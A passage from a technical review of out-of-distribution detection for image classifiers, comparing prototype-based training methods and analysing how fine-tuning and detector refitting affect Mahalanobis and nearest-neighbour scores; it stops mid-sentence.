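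The gain was uneven, however. FPR95 fell from 49.0% to 16.2% on LSUN, a scene dataset, but only from 80.7% to 79.6% on Places365, another scene dataset, where AUROC got worse. On the easier CIFAR-10 task, CIDER and contrastive training had nearly the same FPR95, at 13.0% and 13.7%.

Ming and colleagues also trained CIFAR-100 networks with one loss at a time. Dispersion alone gave 2% classification accuracy and an AUROC of 54.1%, little better than chance, because nothing tied images to their prototypes. Compactness alone gave 75.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 85.7%, and using both gave 75.4% and 87.7%. Compactness alone therefore achieved most of the performance, although Ming and colleagues call dispersion the key to good detection. Compactness already pushes features away from other classes' prototypes, because those prototypes appear in the denominator of its softmax. Adding dispersion raised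 AUROC on LSUN by more than 10 points and lowered it on Places365 by 6.

### How far apart prototypes can be

Geometry limits how far apart the prototypes can be. If K prototypes are all equally far apart, their cosine similarity can't go below −1/(K − 1), so the largest possible angle between them is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 for a hundred. CIDER's ten prototypes for CIFAR-10 were 87.5 degrees apart on average, compared with 67.2 after ordinary training. Spacing 1,000 prototypes equally takes at least 999 dimensions, which is more than the usual 128-dimensional sphere provides.

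In *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zou, Wan and colleagues set the prototypes as far apart as possible before the main training, then keep them fixed while the network learns to match them. On CIFAR-100 with nearest-neighbour scores, this gave an FPR95 of 43.5%, compared with 48.9% for their own run of CIDER. Prototype training therefore does not need moving averages, although the prototypes have to be well placed.

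Zou and colleagues' theory is weaker than their experiment. In one theorem, they claim that the false positive rate is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between them. This can't hold for every kind of unknown input, because a dog whose feature falls among the cats stays there however far away the trucks are. They also state that the total squared distance between prototypes reaches its maximum only when all pairs are equally far apart, but four prototypes reach the same maximum with two at one pole of the sphere and two at the opposite pole. Average separation can therefore be at its maximum while two classes share a position. Their training loss avoids this by pushing every pair towards the same angle.

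### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype fits a class poorly if its members look different from one another. Suppose the class "bear" contains brown bears, with features at −40 degrees, and polar bears, with features at 40 degrees. The prototype is their average, at 0 degrees. Both kinds of bear have a cosine similarity of 0.77 to it, while an unknown animal at 0 degrees has a similarity of 1. Training can pull both kinds towards the middle, but the network then has to discard the differences between them.

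Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some familiar CIFAR-100 images had almost no similarity to their CIDER prototype. Their method, PALM, gives each class six prototypes by default and models it as a weighted mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions:

p(z | c) = Σₖ wₖ Z(κ) exp(κ pₖᵀz)

Here pₖ is the k-th prototype of the class, and wₖ is the weight that links the image to it. An image can belong partly to several prototypes, which is called soft assignment.

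PALM recalculates the weights for each batch. It computes exp(pₖᵀz / 0.05) for every prototype and image of a class, then alternately rescales the rows and columns of this table so that every image has the same total weight and every prototype gets an equal share. Without this balancing, one prototype could end up with all the images.

For example, suppose image A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two prototypes, and image B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.5. If each image is assigned separately, the first prototype receives 88% of A's weight and almost all of B's. After full balancing, it still receives 88% of B's weight, but 88% of A's weight moves to the second prototype. Balancing favors B for the first prototype, even though A is slightly closer to it, because B is much less similar to the second prototype than to the first.

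PALM then keeps the five largest of each image's six weights and updates the prototypes as weighted moving averages with α = 0.999. One loss draws images towards their assigned prototypes. Another draws prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

For detection, PALM uses the Mahalanobis score on features taken before the projection head, so detection doesn't use the prototypes or the sphere. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, its FPR95 was 28.0%, against 40.9% for CIDER in the same comparison. With nearest-neighbour scores, PALM's FPR95 was 30.2%, so the choice of score accounts for little of the difference. Over three training runs, PALM averaged 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

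### Choosing the number for each class

A network that gives every class six prototypes may give apples too many and bears too few. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from fixing the number of prototypes per class in their own PALM network for CIFAR-100. Of its 600 prototypes, 55 nearly coincided with a prototype of another class, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. This happened mainly between similar classes, such as leopards and tigers or roses and tulips.

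Their method, APEX, chooses the number before training. It takes features of the training images from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and fits each class with different numbers of Gaussian clusters. It keeps the number k that gives the lowest value of the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = N(k) · ln n − 2 ln L

N(k) is the number of values the model has to estimate, n is the number of images in the class, and L is the likelihood of the features under the model. More clusters always allow a better fit, but each extra value carries a penalty. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so an extra value is worth including only if it raises ln L by more than 3.1.

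Training otherwise resembles PALM's. The adaptive numbers lowered FPR95 from 33.4% to 30.1% and collisions from 55 to zero. But the two closest prototypes of different classes still had a similarity of 0.987, just below the cutoff for a collision, so some classes remained close together.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues also tested the same set of numbers assigned to the wrong classes, and the result casts doubt on the explanation. Although 18 collisions returned, FPR95 rose only to 30.8%, which is within the variation between runs. They conclude that matching the number to the class is the cornerstone of the method, but the result fits better with most of the gain coming from something else and with collisions doing little harm to detection.

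APEX also changes the test score by dividing each class's squared Mahalanobis distance by 1 + 0.5 × confidence. A class gets high confidence if its prototypes lie close to their own images and far from other classes' prototypes. Confidence is summed over a class's prototypes, so a class with more prototypes gets higher confidence even if their quality is the same. This change lowered FPR95 from 30.1% to 29.3%, a difference that is again within the variation between runs.

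### Adding and removing prototypes during training

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, change the number while the network is learning. Their method, PID, trains for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and adjusts the prototypes between epochs 200 and 300:

- **Birth:** if the images assigned to a prototype have more than twice the average variance for that class, PID splits the prototype in two along the direction of greatest spread.
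- **Death:** PID divides a prototype's distance to the nearest prototype of another class by its distance to the nearest one of its own class. If the ratio is below 2.5, PID removes the prototype.

After each change, the method waits five epochs for the features to settle. On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of fewer than two per class.

The death rule tends to delete prototypes for distinct subtypes, which were the original reason for having several prototypes. Distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so the brown and polar bears, 80 degrees apart, are at a distance of 0.83. Even if the nearest other class is at right angles to both, at a distance of 1, the ratio of the two distances is only 1.2 and both prototypes qualify for removal. This may explain why so few prototypes remained.

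PID still had the lowest FPR95 of these methods on CIFAR-100, at 25.3% with the Mahalanobis score. Without the birth and death of prototypes, it was 43.0%. That is about 10 points worse than the paper's figure for PALM, which also keeps the number of prototypes fixed, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The result also depends on setting the birth threshold to exactly 2.0 times the average variance. FPR95 was 36.7% at 1.9 times and 38.6% at 2.1 times, and all five alternative thresholds gave between 33% and 42%. A developer without samples of the unknown inputs would have no reliable way to find the one good value.

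### Comparing the results

The table gives average FPR95 on the same five unknown datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and ResNet-34 as the network.

| Method | Prototypes per class | Score at test time | FPR95 in its own paper | FPR95 in other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 1 | Nearest neighbours | 46.9% | 40.9% to 48.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | 1, fixed before training | Nearest neighbours | 43.5% | |
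| PALM | 6 | Mahalanobis | 28.0% | 33.4% |
| APEX | Chosen before training | Adjusted Mahalanobis | 29.3% | |
| PID | Varies during training | Mahalanobis | 25.3% | |

The improvement from CIDER to PALM is probably real, because it is larger than the variation in reported results between papers. The differences among the last three methods are harder to trust, because the PALM paper reports a better result than APEX's, and APEX does better only when compared with a weaker run of PALM.

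The advantage of prototypes is also less clear on larger images. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned part of a pre-trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. PALM had an FPR95 of 33.2% and CIDER 37.5%. Supervised contrastive training with a Mahalanobis score, which uses no prototypes in training, had a lower FPR95 of 32.4%, but PALM had a higher AUROC.

Near-OOD inputs are the main weakness of these methods. On the OpenOOD benchmark with CIFAR-100 as the known data, Lu and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 76.9% for PALM and 73.1% for CIDER, compared with 80.3% for softmax confidence from an ordinary classifier. On far-OOD data, PALM reached 93.0%, compared with 77.8% for softmax confidence.

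CIFAR-10 images are an especially hard test for a CIFAR-100 network because the two datasets are so similar. Peng, Yu and colleagues list AUROCs of 76.3% for softmax confidence, 73.3% for CIDER, 70.2% for PALM and 67.7% for PID, the reverse of the ranking on far-OOD data. A plausible reason is that training that pulls varied images of a class together also pulls in similar images of other things.

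### Class names as prototypes

Vision-language models such as CLIP provide prototypes without any training on the known classes. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to place images near their captions on a shared unit sphere. A detector can put each class name in a short phrase and use the phrase's encoding as the class prototype. MCM applies a softmax to an image's similarities to these prototypes and uses the highest probability as the score. NegLabel adds thousands of words unrelated to the known classes and measures how much of the probability still goes to the known classes.

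Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that class names are poor substitutes for visual prototypes. They derive the prototypes that would best classify labelled images and show that each is a weighted sum of image features. A text prototype r may have a part that no weighted sum of image features can produce. If the remaining part has length s, the squared distance from r to the best prototype is at least 2(1 − s), or 0.4 when s = 0.8.

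The theorem doesn't show that this gap harms detection. If the image features vary in every direction, which thousands of images could easily do in CLIP's 512 dimensions, then s = 1 and the bound is zero. If part of a text prototype lies outside the space the image features span, that part is at right angles to every image feature and adds nothing to any similarity. Its only effect is to leave the rest of the prototype shorter, which scales down the similarities for that class.

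The experiments are more persuasive. Hu and colleagues start from text prototypes and adjust them using unlabelled test images that NegLabel classifies as known or unknown with high confidence. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known data, FPR95 was 43.9% for MCM, 25.4% for NegLabel and 12.8% for the adjusted prototypes. The fairest comparison is with AdaNeg, an earlier method with an FPR95 of 18.9%, because it also learns from test images, while MCM and NegLabel don't. CLIP's weights stay fixed. A developer who did change them could recompute the original text prototypes from the class names alone, but would need images to recover the adjustments.

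### How precise the learned geometry has to be

*Don't Break the Boundary* describes prototype-based detectors as relying on a "precisely learned" manifold. For the methods trained on labelled images, this means three measurable properties: how tightly features surround their prototypes, how far apart the prototypes of different classes lie, and how many prototypes each class has. The score and its threshold set the boundary beyond which an input counts as unknown after training, since no loss specifies that boundary or the shape of a surface.

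Ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, show how much detection depends on training. They all use CIFAR-100 and ResNet-34.

| Change to the training | Measure | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER without the dispersion loss | AUROC | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| PALM without the loss between prototypes | FPR95 | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| PALM with temperature 0.05 instead of 0.1 | FPR95 | 28.0% | 49.7% |
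| PALM with temperature 0.2 instead of 0.1 | FPR95 | 28.0% | 52.9% |
| APEX with prototype numbers assigned to the wrong classes | FPR95 | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| PID with birth threshold 2.1 instead of 2.0 | FPR95 | 25.3% | 38.6% |

The temperature controls how strongly training concentrates on the closest competing prototypes. It needs to be set precisely, but the exact number of prototypes per class hardly matters.

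Every row compares separately trained networks, each with a detector fitted to its own features. The drops in performance therefore come from the features, and refitting the detector's statistics doesn't remove them. The table doesn't directly measure how a finished network responds to a small weight update, because changing the temperature for a whole training run may alter the features much more than a short update would. The CIDER ablation is still a reason to check the detector separately after an update. Removing the dispersion loss lowered AUROC by 2 points but classification accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the drop in detection performance.

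Refitting works mostly as it does for an ordinary network, because CIDER, PALM and PID don't use their training prototypes in the score. APEX also needs new confidence values, which depend on the prototypes, so a developer has to keep the projection head and update the prototypes.

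## Theory of what a weight update does to a fitted detector

A weight update can change which inputs a detector accepts even if the detector itself is left unchanged. The update can move the features of known inputs, move the features of unknown inputs, or place a new class in a previously empty region of feature space. Refitting the detector repairs all of the damage only in the first case.

### Three updates to the two-class example

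The two-class example has centres at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction. Its Mahalanobis threshold of 5.99 rejects 5% of familiar inputs.

Suppose an update moves every feature of the right-hand class by (0, 2). A detector with the old statistics still measures distance from (3, 0), so the average squared distance for that class rises from 2 to 6, and it rejects about 42% of the class. Refitting moves the stored mean to (3, 2) and returns the rejection rate to 5%.

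Resetting only the threshold is a poor substitute for refitting the whole detector. If the classes are equally common, accepting 95% of familiar inputs with the old means requires a threshold of about 12. The detector then rejects about 10% of the class that moved and almost none of the other. It also accepts an unknown input at (3, −3), whose squared distance from the old mean is 9. A fully refitted detector would give that input a squared distance of 25 and flag it. Experiments that report FPR95 with old means contain this kind of error.

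Now suppose the known classes stay where they are, but the update moves an unknown input from (0, 4) to (2, 1). Its squared distance falls from 25 to 1² + 1² = 2, and the detector accepts it. Refitting changes nothing, because the known features haven't moved, so the refitted statistics equal the old ones. A threshold just under 2 would reject the input, but also 37% of familiar ones. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM also accept it, with scores of 0.6 (threshold 2.8) and 5.3 (threshold 14).

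Finally, suppose the network learns a new class, foxes, centred at (0, 4), and no old feature moves. A jackal, which is still an unknown class, has its feature at (0, 5). Before the update, its squared distance to the nearest class mean was 3² + 5² = 34. Once the detector includes a mean for foxes, the squared distance falls to 1 and the detector accepts the jackal. Keeping the old statistics would avoid that mistake, but the detector would reject more than 99% of foxes.

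| Update | With old statistics | With refitted statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand class moves by (0, 2) | Rejects 42% of that class | Rejects 5% of that class |
| Unknown moves from (0, 4) to (2, 1) | Accepts the unknown | Accepts the unknown |
| New class appears at (0, 4) | Flags the unknown at (0, 5), but rejects over 99% of the new class | Accepts the unknown, and rejects 5% of the new class |

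*TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) uses the term "manifold crowding" for the loss of empty space to new classes. It reports that after a network had learned CIFAR-10 in five stages, unknown images ended up about 28% closer to the nearest known features, although the old features had drifted little.

### How small shifts add up

A shift of two standard deviations is large, but much smaller shifts can do the same damage if they occur in many directions at once. The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance after whitening, which means rotating the features onto the covariance matrix's own directions and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. A familiar input's squared distance in D whitened directions averages D. If the class moves by δⱼ standard deviations in direction j, the average becomes

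D + Σⱼ δⱼ²

If an update shifts familiar inputs by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 512 directions, their average squared distance rises by 512 × 0.09 = 46, from 512 to 558. The threshold that rejected 5% of these inputs before the shift, about 566, then rejects about 41%. In a detector with only one direction, the same shift would raise false rejections from 5% to 6%.

A large shift in a single direction can have little effect. Moving a class by two standard deviations in one of the 512 directions adds only 4 to the squared distance and raises false rejections to about 6.5%, compared with 42% for the same shift in two dimensions. The random variation that hides near-OOD inputs from the Mahalanobis detector also hides this kind of drift.

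Changes in spread matter even more. If the variance of familiar features rises by 10% in all 512 directions, squared distances rise by 10% on average and false rejections reach about 46%, compared with 6.6% in two dimensions. A change in spread also caused the excess false alarms that Balachandran found without any weight update. Re-centring the stored features removed none of the excess, but correcting both mean and variance using familiar test data removed about 75%. Recomputing the class means after an update but keeping the old covariance matrix could therefore leave much of the problem in place.

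These figures assume independent Gaussian directions. Real features often have heavier tails, which spread out the distances of familiar inputs and raise the threshold, so a given shift would usually cause fewer false alarms. The figures also describe false alarms at a fixed threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure.

### Changes that refitting undoes

Suppose an update changes every feature z, known or unknown, to z′ = Az + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector. Invertible means that another matrix can undo the change, so A may rotate, stretch or shear the feature space but can't flatten it. Recomputing the detector's statistics gives

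- new class means μ′ = Aμ + b
- a new covariance matrix Σ′ = AΣAᵀ

The vector b cancels when the detector subtracts the mean, leaving z′ − μ′ = A(z − μ). The new squared distance is then

(z′ − μ′)ᵀ Σ′⁻¹ (z′ − μ′)
= (z − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹ A (z − μ)
= (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

which is the old distance. Every verdict stays the same, and so does the threshold. The relative Mahalanobis distance has the same property, because its overall mean and covariance change in the same way.

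For example, suppose an update stretches the vertical axis of the two-class example tenfold. The unknown at (0, 4) moves to (0, 40), and the vertical variance rises from 1 to 100. After refitting, the unknown's squared distance is still 3² + 40²/100 = 25. If the detector kept its old statistics, it would reject more than 80% of familiar inputs.

The nearest-neighbour detector tolerates fewer changes to the features. It scales features to length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Rotating all features or multiplying them by the same positive number preserves these angles, so the distances stay the same. Other linear changes generally alter the angles, as does adding a fixed vector.

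Uneven stretching can change which of two inputs is closer to a stored feature. For example, the features p = (1, 0.5, 0) and q = (1, 0, 0.4) are at angles of 27 and 22 degrees to the stored feature (1, 0, 0), so q is closer. If an update triples the third coordinate, q moves to 50 degrees and p is now closer. Recomputing the bank doesn't restore the old order, because the update doesn't change the stored feature. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses uneven scaling in the same way to prove that general linear maps don't preserve the order of distances.

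A classifier can work equally well before and after such a stretch. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives one argument for ignoring invertible linear changes when comparing networks, which is that the next linear layer can reverse them. When it does, the class scores stay the same, but a refitted nearest-neighbour detector may rank inputs differently.

If the developer refits the detector after an update, the exact positions of the features can therefore change, as long as known and unknown inputs stay separated. *Don't Break the Boundary* claims that the boundary of the known region is highly sensitive to updates. This can be true of a boundary computed from old statistics, but a refitted Mahalanobis boundary moves with the features under any invertible linear change.

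Few real updates apply the same linear map to all features. Training can alter many nonlinear layers and move unknown inputs differently from known ones, as in the example where the unknown input moved to (2, 1). The derivation shows that a large movement of features is not in itself evidence of damage, but a particular fine-tuning run may still cause damage.

### How exact the refit has to be

The derivation also assumes exact statistics, but the covariance matrix has to be estimated. In 2,048 dimensions it has about 2.1 million free entries (2,048 × 2,049 / 2, because the matrix is symmetric).

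With N familiar images spread evenly over C Gaussian classes, the squared distance of a fresh familiar input from its own class comes out too large on average by a factor of

(N + C) / (N − C − D − 1)

With 1,000 classes and a million images, the excess is 0.4%. With ten images per class, it is 58%, and a threshold taken from Gaussian theory would reject almost every new in-distribution input. Setting the threshold on held-out images corrects the average, but the errors in individual directions remain and can change the ranking.

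These errors can be worst in the directions that affect the score most. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) notes that, in high dimensions, the estimated variances don't converge to the true ones, and that inverting the matrix makes errors in the small variances immense. Heavy tails make estimation harder. *A Shrinkage Principle for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2016) found in simulations that the error depended only on the ratio of dimensions to samples for Gaussian data, but grew with the number of samples at a fixed ratio for heavy-tailed data.

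With very few images, the refit can lose all information about spread. Suppose a developer keeps 20 images from each of 100 classes and has 2,048-dimensional features. The covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse, so the developer uses the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions the data cover. Unless some features are redundant, all 2,000 images then have a squared distance of exactly 1,900 from their class means, whatever the features are. A threshold based on those distances would be meaningless. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) makes the general point that a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear changes gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as examples.

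The failure also occurs in practice. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports poor detection of unfamiliar user requests when the covariance was estimated from only 60 examples.

One remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ)Σ + ρcI

Here c sets the scale of the identity part, and ρ sets how much weight that part gets. The result is always invertible for positive ρ and c. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses a formula for the ρ that minimises the expected squared error, so the developer doesn't have to tune ρ.

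Another remedy is to drop the directions in which familiar features hardly vary, because dividing by a variance near zero magnifies noise. If the variance in some direction is 0.0001, a movement of 0.05 adds 25 to the squared distance. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) keeps only enough directions to cover 95% or 99% of the variance around the class means. Across three pretrained image networks and four known datasets, this reduced detector beat both the ordinary distance and the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

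Other results suggest that a detector does not need most of the 2.1 million entries. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) found that as few as a tenth of the dimensions sometimes held 99.5% of the variance. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025), a model with a full covariance matrix for each class stopped improving beyond 128 dimensions, where each matrix has 8,256 free entries. A simpler model that ignored correlations between directions outperformed the usual shared matrix on near-OOD data.

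Both remedies weaken the protection against linear changes. Suppose an update shrinks the vertical axis of the two-class example a hundredfold. The unknown at (3, 6) moves to (3, 0.06), and an exact refit still gives a squared distance of 36. But the vertical direction now holds only 0.01% of the variance, so a detector that drops minor directions ignores it, computes a distance of 0 and accepts the input. Shrinkage has a similar effect, because the identity matrix in the blend doesn't stretch or shrink with the features.

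### Keeping unknown inputs away from known ones

When an unknown input's features move in among the known features, as at (2, 1), better estimation can't help detect it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) discusses this failure as feature collapse, which can also happen in ordinary training.

Accuracy doesn't reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, where networks with and without collapse performed equally well.

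One way to prevent collapse is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the network may shrink or stretch distances:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is the distance between two inputs, f gives their features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse because different inputs must have different features.

For example, suppose every familiar input lies within 2 units of some training input, and an unknown input lies at least 10 units from all of them. With K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2, each familiar input's feature lies within 4 units of a training feature, and the unknown's feature lies at least 5 units from every training feature, so a refitted detector using ordinary distance can separate them. This holds however far an update moves the features, as long as the new network satisfies the same bounds. If K_L falls to 0.3, the unknown's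 feature may be only 3 units from a training feature, and separation is no longer guaranteed.

How much the guarantee helps detection depends on the input distance d. If d compares pixels, the constraint offers little protection against near-OOD images, because a photograph of a dog can be closer to a photograph of a cat than two photographs of cats are to each other.

Evidence for the constraint is mixed. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage it by limiting how far each layer can stretch its input, in networks with residual connections, which carry a copy of the input past each layer. When the training data were handwritten digits, the features of clothing pictures overlapped those of the digits in two older network designs but not in their constrained one. Because the networks differed in both design and constraint, this comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect. *Training, Architecture,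 and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the reduction in collapse to the residual connections and reports no significant improvement in detection on more complex tasks.

### Fine-tuning in a linear network

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known theory of how an update distorts features. It analyzes a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a vector v, the head, turns the features into one output, vᵀBx. B is pretrained, and v starts at random or at zero. Fine-tuning changes both B and v to reduce the squared error on new training data.

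The gradient that changes B is

∇_B L = 2 Σᵢ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

where yᵢ is the correct output for training input xᵢ. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, then xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, and the gradient has no effect on Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes features along the directions that the training data cover and leaves features in perpendicular directions as they were. An input that lies partly in each changes only through the part that the training data cover.

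A small example shows why this can harm accuracy. The network initially computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and multiplies it by a head weight of 0.5. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the only training input is (1, 0). Linear probing, which trains only the head, raises the head weight to 1 and makes the network correct on every input. Fine-tuning with very small steps raises the head weight to about 0.83 and b₁ to about 1.20. Their product is 1, so the network is correct on the training input. But b₂ is still 1, so the network outputs about 0.83 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

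The theorem puts a lower limit on this error throughout fine-tuning:

√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

L_OOD is the average squared error on shifted inputs. The other terms are:

- σ, which is positive if the shifted inputs cover every direction
- θ, the largest angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and those outside the training data
- k, the number of features
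- φ, which measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one
- w, the ideal weights of the whole network
- ε, a limit on the error in the pretrained features

The result holds only if the training data leave enough directions uncovered and cos θ is greater than zero. It is informative only when the pretrained features are good enough that ε is smaller than the term before it. Under these conditions, stopping early doesn't remove the error, because the limit applies throughout fine-tuning.

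"OOD" here means covariate shift, so the theorem limits how accurately the network can predict outputs for shifted inputs. The theorem does not involve a detector or an unknown class. In ten tests on real networks, accuracy on shifted data averaged 59.3% with fine-tuning and 66.2% with linear probing, but neither figure measures OOD detection.

By the gradient argument, fine-tuning moves the features of inputs like the training data, which are the inputs whose statistics a distance-based detector stores. The stored statistics therefore no longer match the features. In the numerical example, the training input's feature moves from 1 to 1.20, while the feature of the unknown input (0, 1) stays at 1. A detector that still stores 1 as its mean now scores the unknown input as more typical than the training input, because the unknown input lies exactly at the mean and the training input lies 0.20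 away.

With refitted statistics, the same update can help or harm detection. Both inputs had a feature of 1 before fine-tuning, so no detector could separate them, but afterwards they are 0.20 apart. If b₂ had been 1.2, the unknown would have started 0.20 from the training input, and the update would have moved the training input's feature almost to the unknown's. The distortion is the same in both cases, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether fine-tuning improves or worsens detection, and need experiments with detectors to find out.

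In real networks, fine-tuning also moves features less selectively. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 17 groups of animals and tested it on other varieties from those groups, such as brown and polar bears after training on black and sloth bears. As predicted, features moved farther for inputs like the training data than for the other varieties, but only by 13% (an average of 0.0188 versus 0.0167). These distances alone don't determine how much a Mahalanobis score would change, because that also depends on the variance in each direction.

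Linear probing avoids the problem for most of the detectors described here because it doesn't change the features. ViM is an exception because its score also depends on the head.

Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing followed by fine-tuning, so that the head is already nearly correct when the features start to move. On the animal images, this cut the average movement to 0.0011 and 0.0009. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) shows that this can fail when the new task needs a feature the network lacks. The probed head compensates for the missing feature, so it has to change again once the network learns that feature, and the old features change with it. In the paper's simulation, probing first caused about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning, whereas training the inner layer much more slowly than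 the head caused almost none.

They measure distortion by the error on the original task after refitting the head. A refitted head can undo any invertible linear change in the features, so these changes don't affect the measure, just as they don't affect a refitted Mahalanobis detector. The measure captures how much information about the original task is lost, but a network could keep all of that information and still place an unknown input among the known ones.

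## Comparisons of separately trained models

Without updating any network, researchers can measure how much real networks differ in ways that refitting the detector doesn't remove, which can't be determined from theory. They take many trained networks, fit the same detection method to each one's own features, and test all the detectors on the same unknown images. Because every detector is refitted, as in the ablations of prototype training, the differences in performance come from the features.

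The same detector can perform very differently on separately trained models, even when both are good classifiers. Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis detector on NINCO, a set of images from which pictures of ImageNet classes have been removed. With the SwinV2-B network, which has 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the detector accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images as familiar. With a ViT-B/16 network, which is less accurate at 84.5%, it accepted 31.3%.

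### Why feature length misleads the Mahalanobis distance

Müller and Hein trace much of the problem to the lengths of the feature vectors, also called their norms. If a class's features follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, their squared length averages

tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²

where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all directions. In high dimensions the lengths should barely vary. With 1,024 independent directions of variance 1 and a mean of zero, about 95% of lengths fall between 30.6 and 33.4.

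Feature lengths varied much more in SwinV2-B than in ViT-B/16, both within and between classes. The classes also differed in spread, although the detector uses one covariance matrix for all classes. In a typical direction, the variance of a SwinV2-B class differed from the shared variance by about half, compared with about a fifth for ViT-B/16.

This can let unknown images through. Suppose, for example, that half the features of a class have length 20 and half have length 5, and that both kinds typically point about 6 degrees away from the class's main direction. The long features then lie about 2.1 units to the side of that direction and the short ones about 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.5. An unknown image whose feature has length 5 and points 18 degrees away also lies about 1.5 units to the side. That is only about one standard deviation, so the detector accepts the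 image, even though its angle is three times the class's typical angle.

In SwinV2-B, too, images with short features got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were known or unknown. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the features of unknown images and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains some failures on very simple images, such as a plain black one, which produces little activity in the network and therefore a short feature. The detector failed (an FPR95 of 10% or more) on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a network pretrained by CLIP.

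Refitting can't fix this, because feature length varies from image to image and no single matrix can correct for that. It would undo a change that multiplied every feature by the same number.

### Dividing by the length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature by its length before doing anything else:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

The detector computes the class means and shared covariance from these scaled training features, and scales each new input's feature the same way. In the invented example, the unknown image then lies three standard deviations to the side instead of one.

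On SwinV2-B this cut FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The failures on synthetic images disappeared in all three networks for which the paper's main text gives results. Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet networks on five unknown datasets. Average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the 44 networks improved. The largest drop, from 95.5% to 44.5%, was on a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning. Leaving that network out reduces the average drop only from 7.6 points to 6.6.

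Scaling made detection worse on three networks. Two were vision transformers trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation with regularisation. Their FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. Müller and Hein found that the lengths of augreg features were already close to what a Gaussian predicts, so scaling had little to correct. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, scaling improved detection on 39 of the 44 networks but raised FPR95 by 8 to 13 points on ordinary ResNets.

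The two ResNet-50 networks share an architecture and differ in training. The table gives their average FPR95 on the five datasets.

| Detector | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% |

Contrastive training appears to severely harm detection with the plain Mahalanobis distance, but it looks better than ordinary training with any of the other three detectors. A test with one detector therefore can't establish that a change in training has damaged the features in general.

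### Adjusting the length instead of removing it

If scaling helps some networks and harms others, a partial adjustment might do better. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, replace the feature z with

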